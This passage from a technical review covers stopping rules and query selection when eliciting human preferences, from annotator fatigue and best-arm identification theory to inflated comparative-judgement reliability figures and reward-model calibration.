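Even rested people are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days, and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. That rate would result if each answer were independently right 80% of the time. At that accuracy, both rules need few answers. A fixed budget of five answers gives an error of about 6%, and stopping at a lead of 2 gives the same error after three answers on average. The savings in the running example are large because the choice there is much closer than most.

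The same study discarded 151 of its 972 original judgements because of incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks or abnormal annotator behaviour. A designer who needs 65 usable judgements and expects to lose them at that rate should plan to collect 77.

Some evidence suggests that long sessions tire people. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* reports severe fatigue among participants who compared robot videos, with a hard stop at 30 minutes to keep the fatigue from getting worse. Comparing every pair would have required 153 judgements, or nearly two hours at their pace. The study also shows that time alone does not fully measure burden. Participants took 6 minutes 16 seconds to give feedback in their own words, about two minutes longer than to fill in a questionnaire, but rated it less mentally and physically demanding.

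People also accept longer sessions when they control them. In the robot-signal study, participants could answer queries or browse a library of behaviours, and stopped when they were satisfied. They spent 415 seconds on about 15 queries and another 654 seconds browsing. The study included browsing partly because repeated rating questions are known to tire people and lower their motivation.

Brown and colleagues found little sign of fatigue over 31 comparisons. The teachers sped up gradually, without the sudden jump in speed that would suggest they had given up, and only one of the 35 who completed a survey mentioned boredom. Faster teachers agreed with the others as often as slower ones did. The teachers chose the left and right options about equally often, which rules out clicking the same button throughout but not clicking at random. Their sessions lasted well under half an hour. All of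 them were unpaid volunteers with a professional interest in the question, so less interested people might tire sooner.

Xu and colleagues cite earlier research on satisficing, in which respondents answer less carefully as a long questionnaire goes on. Preference studies seldom measure this effect because researchers design their studies to avoid it. The user study for *CRED*, for example, tested only three conditions to avoid tiring participants.

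Suppose the person in the example is right 60% of the time for the first 30 answers, and less often after that. The system doesn't account for the change and still stops at a lead of 8.

| Chance of a right answer after the 30th | Error with 65 answers | Error at a lead of 8 | Average answers at a lead of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5% | 4% | 37 |
| 0.55 | 12% | 8% | 43 |
| 0.50 | 23% | 19% | 48 |

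Fatigue affects the threshold slightly less because half of its sessions end before the person tires. But if answers become random after the 30th, sessions that continue past that point end with the wrong option 37% of the time, while the system still reports 96% confidence.

Under the fixed budget, the extra questions make the result worse. After 30 answers, the majority is wrong 14% of the time (counting a tie as a coin toss). Adding 35 random answers raises this to 23%, because a majority vote counts them the same as the careful ones. More questions help only while the person is paying attention, so the length of a session should depend on when answers start to deteriorate as well as on how many the formula requires.

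### Adaptive tests that stop at a precision target

Educational testing has long involved the same choice. A computerised adaptive test picks each question based on the answers so far, and it can either ask a fixed number of questions or stop once its estimate of the person's position on a scale is precise enough. The usual measure of precision is the standard error of that estimate.

The designer can estimate how many questions a precision target requires. If positions in the population have a standard deviation of 1, then

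standard error = 1 / √(1 + total information from the answers)

where "information" is Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the probability of an answer changes with the person's position. A common target of 0.30 requires a total of 1/0.09 − 1, or about 10.1. A yes-or-no question contributes at most a²/4, where a is the question's discrimination, or how well it separates people at nearby positions. With a discrimination of 1, the test needs about 40 well-chosen questions. With a discrimination of 2, it needs about 10.

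Xu and colleagues compared their own method with an adaptive test that had this target. The test worked well on the simulated food preferences, halving the number of comparisons with a small loss of accuracy. The median standard error fell from 1.00 to 0.18 over 20 comparisons, and 85% of the sessions ended early because they reached the target.

On the PrimeX opinion survey, the lowest median standard error was 0.61, which by the formula above corresponds to about 1.7 units of information from ten questions. At that rate, the test would need about 60 questions to reach the target of 0.30, and only 33 were available. The precision target was therefore effectively a fixed budget of ten questions.

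On the World Values Survey, the test reached its target but stopped too soon. It asked 6.7 questions on average and achieved 31.2% of the accuracy gain available from a respondent's full set of answers, while fixed-length tests of up to ten questions achieved at most 40.8%. Neither version did well, because the test places everyone on a single scale and people's values vary in more than one way. It can measure someone's position on that scale precisely and still predict their other answers badly.

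All three comparisons use recorded or simulated answers. They measure how many questions each rule asks, but not how long people take to answer or whether they become less careful.

### Who pays for each rule

Under a fixed budget, people with clear preferences waste the most time. The person who is right 70% of the time spends about 33 of the 43 minutes on questions that hardly change the result. The person with no preference also spends 43 minutes, but at least knows beforehand when the session will end.

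A threshold moves this burden to the people who are close to indifferent. Suppose nine people are right 70% of the time and a tenth has no preference. A fixed budget takes 65 answers from each person, or 650 in total. Stopping at a lead of 8 takes about 244, and the tenth person gives 64 of those on average, more than a quarter. The nine save half an hour each, while the tenth saves almost nothing and risks a session of nearly two hours unless the designer adds a cap. The tenth person also benefits least from answering, since either option would suit them equally well.

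The burden is heavier if the system learns how noisy the answers are but still requires 95% confidence. Someone who is right 55% of the time must then give 136 answers on average, which takes an hour and a half. A value-based rule that deducts 0.005 bits for each question would stop after 42 answers on average from the same person, or 28 minutes, but with a 20% chance of a wrong choice.

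## How the stopping rule changes which queries are best

When there are more than two options, the stopping rule also affects which query the system should ask next, because a question that is useful when others will follow it can be a poor choice for the last one.

### One question left, or two

Suppose a system has to recommend one of four holidays, two at the beach and two in the mountains. It gives each beach holiday a 30% chance of being the person's favourite and each mountain holiday a 20% chance. The person always answers correctly. If their favourite is at the beach, they prefer both beach holidays to both mountain ones, and the reverse holds if it is in the mountains. Someone who prefers the mountains is equally likely to choose either beach holiday when comparing the two.

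With one question left, the system should compare the two beach holidays and recommend the winner. It is right whenever the favourite is at the beach, which is 60% of the time. If it compares a beach holiday with a mountain one instead, it learns only the type of the favourite and has to guess between the two holidays of that type, so it is right 50% of the time.

With two questions left, the system should first ask which type of holiday the user prefers and then compare the two holidays of that type, which always reveals the favourite. If it compares the two beach holidays first, its best second question is about the type. When the answer is "mountains", it has to guess between the two mountain holidays, so it is right only 80% of the time overall.

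The best first query also depends on the threshold when the system stops at a given level of confidence.

| When the system stops | Best first query | Result | Result with the other query first |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one question | The two beach holidays | 60% correct | 50% correct |
| After two questions | Beach against mountain | 100% correct | 80% correct |
| At 55% confidence | The two beach holidays | 1 question | 2 questions |
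| At 95% confidence | Beach against mountain | 2 questions | 2.4 questions on average |

Greedy selection can start with the wrong query. If the system scores queries by the chance of a correct recommendation, it first compares the two beach holidays even when it has two questions. If it scores them by information gain, it makes the opposite mistake and asks about the type even when it has only one question, because asking about the type gains 0.97 bits about the favourite and the beach comparison gains 0.6. Neither score depends on how many questions remain.

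If the person might leave after the first question, asking about the type first is better when the chance that they stay is above one in three.

A system that knows its budget can plan backwards. Let V_n be the chance of a correct recommendation when n questions remain and the system uses them as well as possible:

V_0 = the probability of the most likely favourite

V_n = the highest average of V_(n−1), over the possible answers, that any single query can give

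With a fixed budget, the last question is chosen only to improve the recommendation, while earlier questions are also chosen for the later questions they make possible. The best plan can be found by dynamic programming, as in value-based stopping, but with a limit on the number of questions instead of a penalty for each one. With ten options and 20 questions, there are about 10³⁹ sequences of queries and answers, so exact planning is usually impractical. A compromise that needs less computation is to choose every question but the last by information gain, and the last by the chance of a correct recommendation. In the holiday example, this gives the best plan for both budgets.

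### Track-and-Stop

Research on best-arm identification examines how to choose queries over much longer sessions. Each query returns a noisy score for one option instead of a comparison between two, and the system divides its queries among K options.

Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, gives a formula for the value of a division when the scores are normally distributed with variance 1. If the best option receives a share w_b of the queries and a rival receives w_j, evidence that the best option beats this rival builds up at the rate

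(w_b w_j / (w_b + w_j)) × (difference in average score)² / 2

The rival with the lowest rate determines how fast the error falls. If one option leads four others by the same margin, the best division gives the leader a third of the queries and each rival a sixth, because the leader's score matters in all four comparisons. If one rival is closer to the leader than the rest, it needs a larger share than the other rivals.

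The system doesn't know the average scores at the start, so it has to learn the right division as it goes. Track-and-Stop, which Aurélien Garivier and Emilie Kaufmann published in 2016, does this under fixed confidence:

1. It estimates the average score of every option from the results so far.
2. It calculates the best division of queries as if those estimates were correct.
3. It queries an option that has received less than its share.
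4. It stops when the evidence against every other possible winner is strong enough for the permitted error δ.

As δ approaches zero, the expected number of queries approaches T* ln(1/δ). *Open Problem* gives the constant:

1/T* = max over w of min over λ of Σ w_k KL(μ_k, λ_k)

Here μ is the true list of average scores, and λ is any list in which a different option is best. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence one score for option k provides, on average, against λ. The formula gives the division w that builds up evidence fastest against the alternative that is hardest to rule out. Garivier and Kaufmann proved that no method that keeps its error below δ on every instance (every possible list of average scores) can have a smaller constant. Track-and-Stop reaches this limit on every instance without knowing in advance how hard the choice is.

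Degenne (2023), in *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification*, points out that a suitable stopping rule keeps the error below δ no matter how the system chooses its queries. Poor early choices make the session longer, but the guarantee still holds.

### Why no method is best for every fixed budget

If the first scores are misleading, a system with a fixed budget may spend its remaining queries on the wrong options, and it can't ask more before it has to answer. With a large budget, such sessions are rare, but they account for most of the errors. A method can therefore come close to the ideal division of queries among the options in typical sessions and still make more errors than one that used the ideal division from the start.

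*Open Problem* asked whether any method could be the best on every instance. Goldberger proved that none can when there are three or more options. The benchmark is the best fixed allocation, which someone who knew the true averages would choose in advance. For every method whose error approaches zero, there is an instance on which the error falls more slowly than under that allocation, by a factor of at least 1 + ln(K)/8, where K is the number of options. The theorem covers yes-or-no scores, normal scores with known variance and other standard families.

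The proof is easiest to follow with three options:

1. Start with an instance in which option 1 is slightly ahead of option 2 and option 3 is far behind.
2. Create two variants. In one, option 2 is well ahead of option 1. In the other, option 3 is far ahead of both.
3. Suppose a variant is true but the scores happen to look like those of the original instance. The method can't tell the difference, so it divides its queries as it would on the original.
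4. To match the best fixed allocation on the first variant, that division must give options 1 and 2 the whole budget between them. To match it on the second, it must give option 3 at least 1/(1 + √2)², or 17%.

These shares add up to 117%, so the method must fall short on at least one variant. Each further option j adds 1/(1 + √(j − 1))², bringing the total to 142% for five options and 180% for ten. Goldberger's simpler expression, 1 + ln(K)/8, is a lower bound on this total.

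Some methods come fairly close to this limit. Degenne notes that Successive Rejects, which drops the worst-looking option at the end of each phase, loses a factor proportional to log K with normal scores. Equal division can lose a factor of K. For some tasks, however, no method has a better worst case than equal division. One such task is checking whether any option falls below an acceptable level. Any option could be the only bad one, and someone who knew which it was would spend almost every query on it.

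### Two options

With two options, whether the stopping rule changes the best queries depends on the type of score. *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* shows that the best method for normal scores with known variances divides the queries in proportion to the standard deviations. An option whose scores have twice the standard deviation of the other's therefore receives two thirds of the queries. In this case, fixed-budget and fixed-confidence methods need approximately the same number of queries to reach a very small error probability.

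For yes-or-no scores, the best fixed allocation needs fewer queries than any fixed-confidence method, but choosing that allocation requires knowing the options' success rates in advance. Degenne proved that no single method can match it on every instance. The proof shows a gap only when at least one option has a success rate of about one in a billion or less. At ordinary rates, dividing queries equally among the options is close to the best possible.

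*On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification* also explains much of the earlier reduction in queries from confidence-based stopping. When a system knows the two average scores but not which option has which, a sequential test needs about a quarter as many queries as a fixed budget to reach a very small error. This advantage disappears when the system doesn't know the averages.

The same thing happens in the two-option example. If the system knows that the person is right 60% of the time, each further tenfold cut in error eventually takes about 28 more answers on average with a threshold and 113 with a fixed budget. If the system doesn't know how reliable the person is, the threshold takes about 114. The threshold is still useful because the designer doesn't need to know the person's reliability in advance.

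### What the limits mean for 20 questions

All of these results describe how fast the error falls as it approaches zero, and 20 answers are far from that limit. In the two-option example, the asymptotic rate gives an error of e^(−0.0204 × 20), or 66%, after 20 answers, but the actual error is 19%. The rate correctly describes how fast the error falls for very large budgets, but it omits a factor that matters a great deal for small ones.

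A modestly lower rate may also have little effect. Needing 17% more queries is like having 17 answers instead of 20, which raises the error in the example from 19% to 20%. By comparison, the choice between the two first questions in the holiday example made a difference of 20 percentage points.

Two methods with the same limiting performance can take very different amounts of time in practice. *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* compared stopping thresholds in a million simulated sessions per setting. On a hard instance, a threshold that is optimal in the limit took about three times as long as less conservative thresholds with similar error rates. A threshold designed for a single check stopped sooner, but its error rate sometimes exceeded the permitted level.

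Goldberger's theorem rules out a method that matches the ideal for everyone at once, but a designer can still find the best method for a particular group of people. If the designer can say how common different preferences are, planning backwards gives the lowest average error for a given budget, although it may work badly for people with unusual preferences. When exact planning is too slow, the designer can simulate 20-question sessions with several acquisition functions and compare the results, since an asymptotic guarantee is weak evidence about which function will do best.

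Adaptive selection can still be better than dividing the queries equally. Goldberger cites a 2025 method by Imbens and colleagues that achieves a better asymptotic rate when there are at least three options and their scores are normally distributed with equal variance.

### Finding informative comparisons and certifying them

Preference queries usually compare two options. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, study how to use such comparisons to find a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others more than half the time. The system can identify the winner by showing that it beats every other option, or by showing that each of the other options loses to another.

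The indirect route helps when the winner is nearly tied with a rival that loses clearly to a third option. This can't happen under the Bradley–Terry model, where the best option is every other option's strongest opponent. It can happen only when preferences don't fit on a single scale, such as those of a group whose members disagree.

To rule out an option indirectly, the system first has to find an opponent that beats it, then collect enough answers to be confident of the result. Suppose s of the K options beat it with a probability of at least 0.5 + Δ. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the two parts cost

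finding an opponent: K / (sΔ²)

certifying the result: ln(1/δ) / Δ²

Certification takes fewer queries against a strong opponent, but there may be few strong opponents to find. For example, one of 50 options might lose to 25 others at least 60% of the time, with only one of those 25 beating it 80% of the time.

| Opponent the system looks for | Cost of finding it | Total at 90% confidence | Total at 99.9% confidence |
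|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 25 | 200 | 430 | 891 |
| The strongest one | 556 | 581 | 632 |

The confidence threshold changes which queries are best from the start of the session. At 90% confidence, the system should settle for an opponent that is easy to find, but at 99.9% it should spend more of its early queries looking for the strongest one. The formula omits constants, so only the comparison between the totals is meaningful, but problems of this size clearly suit a pool of annotators better than one person.

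Saad and colleagues also found that the guaranteed bound on the average number of queries can be much lower than the bound on a high percentile. An occasional failed search adds little to the average, because the system can repeat it. A bound that holds in all but a fraction δ of sessions requires the search itself to succeed with probability 1 − δ. For the option that is hardest to rule out, this multiplies the number of queries needed to find an opponent by ln(1/δ).

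The guarantee on the average number of queries and the guarantee for nearly every session can differ by a factor of up to K, the number of options, when one option is much harder to rule out than the others. Saad and colleagues proved that this gap is unavoidable. A fixed budget has to be enough for nearly every session, including those in which the search goes badly, so a designer with 50 options who budgets from the average could be short by a factor of up to about 50.

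In simulations with 64 options, Saad and colleagues' method needed fewer comparisons than MidSearch, which relies on the winner's own comparisons. Explore–Verify, which looks for strong opponents and then checks them, was sometimes competitive, but the number of comparisons it needed rose much faster as the number of options increased to 900.

### How strict each comparison should be

A knockout tournament can also find the winner. In *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, Wang and Ding (2026) divide the options into blocks, hold a tournament in each and compare each block's winner with the current champion. For a fixed margin and permitted error, the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the number of options.

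A knockout tournament doesn't need the same confidence in every match. The first round can use 61% of the permitted error, the second 15% and the third 7%. With 16 options, the first round has eight matches and the last has one, so being less strict in the early rounds saves more queries. The result is still reliable because the best option plays only one match per round, and mistakes in matches between other options don't affect whether it wins.

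Each match is itself a small sequential test. If δ is the permitted error for the match, it ends after n answers once the share of wins differs from one half by more than

√(ln(2n(n + 1)/δ) / (2n))

The n(n + 1) term lets the system check after every answer without knowing how close the options are. For someone who chooses their preferred option 60% of the time, a test with δ = 5% takes about 860 answers. If the system knows in advance that the preference is at least this strong, the fixed budget of 150 answers from Hoeffding's inequality is enough. Wang and Ding similarly found that knowing a lower limit on the winner's margin removes a logarithmic factor from the number of queries their method needs. Information about how hard the choice is can therefore justify a fixed budget for each pair, even when the system chooses the pairs adaptively.

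### The same answers for three different targets

The best query also depends on what the system has to be confident about. Zhao and Jun compare selection methods designed for different targets. Suppose the system could ask about any of the following pairs, and options C and D are clearly worse than A.

| Pair | Estimated difference in reward | Margin of error | Margin minus difference |
|---|---|---|---|
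| A and B, the two leading options | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| A and C | 2.0 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| C and D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A system designed to estimate parameters accurately would ask about A and C, because the size of the difference between them is most uncertain. But every plausible value, from 0.8 to 3.2, favours A, so the answer is unlikely to change a prediction.

A system that needs to predict every pair should ask about C and D. The last column of the table gives Zhao and Jun's greedy score, which is how much the margin of error has to shrink before the system can tell which option in a pair is better. The system can stop when the score is negative for every pair.

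To find the best option, the system should compare A and B rather than C and D, whose order doesn't matter. Zhao and Jun aim to predict the preference in every pair, because a reward model for language-model training has to rank all the responses as well as identify the best one.

If the acquisition function and the stopping rule have different targets, the system wastes questions. Zhao and Jun illustrate this with d unrelated pairs, where the reward difference is a small ε in one pair and 1 in all the others. Ignoring constants and logarithms, always choosing the pair with the widest margin of error takes d/ε² labels, because it keeps narrowing the margins on every pair until it can tell which option is better in the closest pair. Their greedy score takes d + 1/ε². With 20 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 2,000 labels against 120.

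Their greedy method takes a labelling budget as an input, but the budget only determines when the method stops. A query's score doesn't depend on how many labels remain.

### Batches

Stopping only between batches makes sessions longer. In the two-option example with a required lead of 8, checking only after every ten answers raises the average from 37 answers to 44, and checking after every 20 raises it to 51. The extra answers also reduce the error, from 3.8% to 2.6% with batches of ten and 2.0% with batches of 20. Checking after every answer but requiring a lead of 9 gives an error of 2.5% with 43 answers on average. At similar accuracy, batches of ten therefore need only about two more answers than checking after every answer. If all the questions are in one batch, the rule becomes a fixed budget.

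Batches also prevent the system from using one answer to choose the next query. In the holiday example, a system that has to send both questions together does best by asking about the type and comparing the two beach holidays. It is right 80% of the time, compared with 100% when it can wait for the first answer.

The other method in Zhao and Jun's paper fixes the number of labels in each round before the round begins. After a round, it sets aside the pairs it can already predict and halves the difference it tries to detect. Each halving takes about four times as many labels, so if the same pairs remain unsettled, the last round contains roughly three quarters of the total. The method can't end that round early, even if the first few labels settle every pair. The method of Saad and colleagues has a similar delay because it can stop only at the end of a stage, and each stage is twice as long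 as the one before.

Zhao and Jun's method then repeats every query from its main rounds. It uses the first set of answers to choose the queries and the second to train the final reward model, because the mathematical guarantee for that model requires the choice of queries to be independent of the answers used to fit it. Repeating the queries doubles the number of labels in the main phase, even though the system has already identified the preferred option in every pair before the repetition begins.

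## When the confidence signal misleads

A system that follows a confidence-based rule exactly can still stop at the wrong time if its measure of confidence is wrong. The best-documented example comes from comparative judgement, a marking method in which assessors compare pairs of essays or other work.

### High reliability from random answers

Adaptive comparative judgement pairs items that earlier answers place close together, because a comparison with an obvious winner reveals little. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes an early trial in which 28 judges compared 357 design portfolios. The first four rounds worked like a Swiss chess tournament, where players meet opponents with the same number of wins. Later pairs were chosen to give one portfolio about 2:1 odds of winning. The trial met its stopping conditions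 after 17 rounds, when the judges had compared fewer than 6% of the possible pairs. The reported reliability was 0.95.

This figure is the scale separation reliability, for which Kinnear and colleagues give the formula

reliability = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

SD is the standard deviation of the estimated scores, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. In the portfolio trial, the standard deviation was about 3 and a typical standard error was 0.67, which gives 1 − 0.67²/3², or 0.95.

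A wider spread of scores raises this figure even if the spread comes from chance. In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) simulated adaptive judging and obtained values above 0.8 from random data, which contain no real differences.

Suppose eight essays are equally good, the judges toss a coin for every comparison, and each round pairs essays with the same number of wins. After three rounds, one essay always has three wins, three have two, three have one and one has none. Eight essays of different quality, compared by judges who never made a mistake, would produce the same totals, so the totals look like a clear order of quality even though they come entirely from chance.

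The problem arises even when the essays really differ. Hamilton and Tawn (2024) explain in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* that when two strong essays are compared, one has to win, and beating a strong rival pushes the winner's estimated score very high. Enough comparisons between the two would correct this, but most assessments collect too few.

Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, looked for the same inflation in judgements of real English essays. Reliability was 0.97 with adaptive pairing, 0.82 when judges compared every pair in a subset of the essays, and 0.70 in a separate non-adaptive study. Yet the non-adaptive scores agreed slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, so the higher reliability did not mean the scores were more accurate.

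The adaptive scores had a standard deviation of 4.65, compared with 1.77 in the non-adaptive study. These figures imply fairly similar typical standard errors, about 0.8 and 1.0, so most of the difference in reliability comes from the spread of the scores.

### How much better estimation helps

Hamilton and Tawn reply that the problem comes largely from how analysts estimate the scores. An item that wins all its comparisons has no finite best-fitting score, so most software applies a penalty that pulls extreme scores toward the middle. A common one, the ε-adjustment, depends on the share of comparisons an item has won. Adaptive pairing matches items of similar strength, so strong and weak items both win about half of their comparisons, and the penalty is close to zero for the items that need it most.

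Another penalty, the α-adjustment, treats every item as if it had also won and lost a small fraction of a comparison against every other item. With α = 0.3 and 150 essays, this adds 0.3 wins and 0.3 losses in total to each essay. An essay with a very high score should almost never lose to the weakest ones, so even a fraction of a loss to each of them pulls its score down. Hamilton and Tawn applied both penalties to the essay data and compared the resulting standard deviations.

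| Estimation method | Adaptive pairing | Random pairing | All data combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.60 | not finite | 1.52 |
| ε-adjustment, ε = 0.3 | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| α-adjustment, α = 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| α-adjustment, α = 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The combined data contain about twice as many judgements per essay as either main study, so the spread of their scores is the best estimate of the true spread. The α-adjustment brings the spread under adaptive pairing close to that estimate. However, the stronger setting appears to compress the scores under random pairing, and the right setting depends on how adaptive the pairing is.

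Hamilton and Tawn therefore propose a correction based on simulation. The analyst estimates the scores, then uses those estimates to simulate many new assessments with the same pairing rule. The analyst calculates the average difference between the simulated estimates and the scores that generated them, and subtracts it from the original estimates. In simulated assessments of 100 items, this removed nearly all the bias. Hamilton and Tawn could not test the correction on the essay data because it requires the exact pairing rule, which was not available for that study.

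### Checking a reliability figure

The inflation is worst in early rounds, when ending the session can do the most damage. After Bramley's criticism, the software company behind the adaptive method ran its own simulations and changed the procedure. It recommended pairing items at least 1.5 units apart, which gives the stronger one about 4.5:1 odds of winning, and ignoring the reliability figure for the first 15 rounds. With a gap of 2.5 units, 12 rounds are enough. Kimbell reports that Bramley considered the smaller gap sensible and agreed that it required 15 rounds, but still asked whether adaptive pairing was worth the trouble. The simulations support keeping it, because when judges could distinguish the items well, adaptive pairing reached a given level of true reliability up to ten rounds earlier than random pairing.

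A high reliability figure is a warning sign when other evidence doesn't support it. In one study that Kimbell describes, two teams of judges ranked the same essays on the theory of knowledge. The reliability was 0.95, but the two rankings correlated at only 0.64. In two mathematics studies with reliability of about 0.9, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87. Having a second team judge the same items is a better check than splitting one adaptive session in half afterwards, because in a single session each half's answers influence which pairs appear in the other half.

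Kinnear and colleagues found the same pattern across many studies. Average reliability was 0.92 in 19 adaptive sessions and 0.85 in 32 non-adaptive sessions with a similar range of comparisons per item. But random pairing doesn't guarantee an accurate figure. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, a 2022 paper, notes that the statistic can also be too high when judges apply different standards. A system that learns a group's preferences could therefore report high reliability while its members disagree about what they want.

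### A score that stays high after the system has learned

Some acquisition functions are useful for choosing a query but useless for deciding when to stop. Volume removal is a clear case. For a query with options A and B, its score is

score = 1 − P(A)² − P(B)²

where P(A) and P(B) are the system's predicted probabilities of each answer. The score has a maximum of 1/2, which it reaches when the two answers are equally likely. A query with two identical options always meets this condition, so it always has the highest possible score. Bıyık and colleagues proved this for any number of options K, where the maximum is 1 − 1/K.

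A system that stops when the highest volume-removal score falls below 0.4 will never stop if it can ask about identical options, because the highest score stays at 0.5 however much the system has learned. If the designer instead sets the threshold above 0.5, the system stops before the first question.

Removing identical options from the list of possible queries does not solve the problem. In the two-option example, where the person names their true preference 60% of the time, the score starts at 0.5 and is still 0.483 when one option leads by 8 answers. Even if the system became certain of the preference, the score would only fall to 0.48, whereas information gain falls toward zero as the system becomes certain.

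Volume removal often chooses queries well because the search for the highest-scoring query is imperfect. Bıyık and colleagues point out that the search tends to settle on a query that scores best only among similar ones, and such a query may be informative. The best score the system finds therefore depends partly on how thoroughly it searches. If a developer improves the search, the system may ask worse questions and its stopping signal may rise.

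Before using an acquisition function as a stopping signal, a designer can test it on a query with two identical options. A suitable function gives this query the lowest possible score, as information gain does. The designer can also simulate a person whose preferences the system already knows and check that every query scores close to zero.

### The selected query and the whole pool

A stopping signal can come from the query the system has just selected or from all the queries it could ask. The selected query is usually a poor guide to overall progress because the system chose it for being difficult. For example, a system predicting preferences for 100 pairs might assign 99% probability to one option in 95 of them and 50% to each option in the other five. Uncertainty sampling keeps selecting these near-ties, so the entropy of the next answer stays at 1 bit even though the average expected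 error across all 100 pairs is only about 3.5%.

Pullar-Strecker and colleagues measured how well each signal correlated with the accuracy of a classifier, a system that sorts examples into categories. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together perfectly.

| Signal | Source | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on selected examples | Latest batch | 0.55 |
| Accuracy on newly labelled examples | Latest batch | 0.53 |
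| Average uncertainty | Unlabelled pool | 0.69 |
| Share of predictions that stay the same | Unlabelled pool | 0.73 |
| Agreement among several recent classifiers | Fixed sample of the pool | 0.85 |
| Variance of uncertainty | Unlabelled pool | 0.27 |

Signals from the pool generally did better, but the last row shows that using the pool doesn't guarantee a good result. The variance of uncertainty can fall because the system has become confident about everything or because it is equally unsure about everything.

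The two best signals in the table measure whether predictions change as new labels arrive. A preference-learning system could do the same by refitting its model after each batch and counting how many predicted winners have changed. This count is informative only when there are many pairs. In the two-option example, if the first two answers both favour A, the prediction has not changed, and a system that stops for this reason has a 31% chance of being wrong.

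A pool average can also hide uncertainty about the two leading options, which matters most when the system only has to recommend the best one.

### Thresholds that most runs never reached

Even a sensible signal may level off above the threshold. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues tested this in the early 2020s by comparing 13 stopping criteria on nine classification data sets. They randomly split each data set 30 times, for up to 270 runs per criterion. The study covers classification rather than preferences, and its main results come from support vector machines, an older kind of classifier.

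Only six of the 13 stopping criteria triggered a stop in every run. One criterion, which required the highest entropy in the unlabelled pool to fall to 0.01, did so in 11% of runs, all on one data set. Its inventors had suggested thresholds of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and Pullar-Strecker and colleagues used the loosest. A single ambiguous example can keep the highest entropy above any of these values. Some runs might have stopped later, since each experiment ended when 500 unlabelled examples remained, but by then the system would have used far more labels than it needed.

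A criterion that stops every time may still stop too early. Three of the six reliable criteria usually stopped while accuracy was still rising quickly. The two based on stable predictions stopped close to the point where accuracy levelled off, though one of them failed on a data set when the researchers switched to neural networks.

To compare early and late stopping, Pullar-Strecker and colleagues calculated the total cost

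C = (1 − a)mn + jl

Here a is the accuracy when labelling stops, m is the cost of one mistake, n is the number of predictions the system will make in use, j is the number of labels and l is the cost of each label. The first example is a system that reads 336,000 mammograms, where each mistake costs $10,742 on average and each label costs $13.60. One percentage point of accuracy is worth about $36 million, enough to pay for 2.6 million labels, so late stopping is best. The second example is an advertiser who makes 2,000 predictions, where each mistake costs $20 and each label costs $1. One percentage point is worth only $400, enough to pay for 400 labels.

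The formula cannot be applied directly to a run that never stops, because there is no stopping point at which to measure accuracy. Leaving such runs out makes unreliable criteria look good, because the average then contains only their successes. When Pullar-Strecker and colleagues left them out, the entropy criterion that stopped on one data set appeared to perform well. They preferred to give each failed run the lowest accuracy and highest number of labels that any criterion had recorded on the same data set as the run.

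A designer can check for this problem in a pilot by plotting the signal after every batch. If it levels off above the threshold and accuracy on a random test sample has stopped improving, more questions won't help. The designer can then change the signal, loosen the threshold or have the system stop when the signal levels off. A cap prevents an endless session in the meantime, but a system that always reaches its cap is using a fixed budget.

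### Reward models that are confidently wrong

A threshold can also stop the questioning too early when the model is overconfident. Calibration tests check for this by grouping predictions with similar stated probabilities and comparing those probabilities with the share of predictions that are right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between them, weighted by the size of each group. Among 200 predictions stated at 95%, a calibrated model gets 190 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. If only 180 are right, the model is almost certainly overconfident.

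Reward models that judge language-model responses vary widely in calibration error. On the RewardBench test, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports 26.7% for a baseline model and 5.2% for its best variant. If the baseline were overconfident by that amount at every confidence level, its predictions made with 95% confidence would be right only 68% of the time.

It is easier to rank predictions by how likely they are to be right than to estimate those probabilities. In *CAMEL* (2026), a reward model was more accurate when it favoured one response by a wider margin. The margin is therefore useful for choosing which comparisons to send to a person, but a designer cannot tell from this result which margin corresponds to 95% accuracy. The researchers also measured the relationship on training examples, where accuracy may be unusually high.

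*WildReward* (2026) converts margins into probabilities by fitting a logistic curve to half of a test set. The model was well calibrated on the other half. For a stopping rule, the comparisons used in the calibration test should be a random sample, because those selected by the acquisition function include too many hard cases to show how well calibrated the model is on ordinary ones.

Many systems estimate their uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of separately trained reward models. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several such methods. It gives each response a range of plausible rewards, centred on the ensemble's average and wider when the members disagree. The system counts as confident about a comparison when the two ranges don't overlap. For example, if the first response's range is 1.6 to 2.4 and the second's is 0.6 to 1.4, the system counts as confident that the first is better.

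The members of an ensemble can agree and all be wrong. In one common design, they are small networks that take the same representation of the text from one pretrained language model as input. If that representation leaves out something people care about, such as whether a citation is genuine, every member may make the same mistake, and more comparisons of the same kind may only make them agree more closely. *RewardUQ* found that the pretrained model's size and earlier training had the greatest effect on performance.

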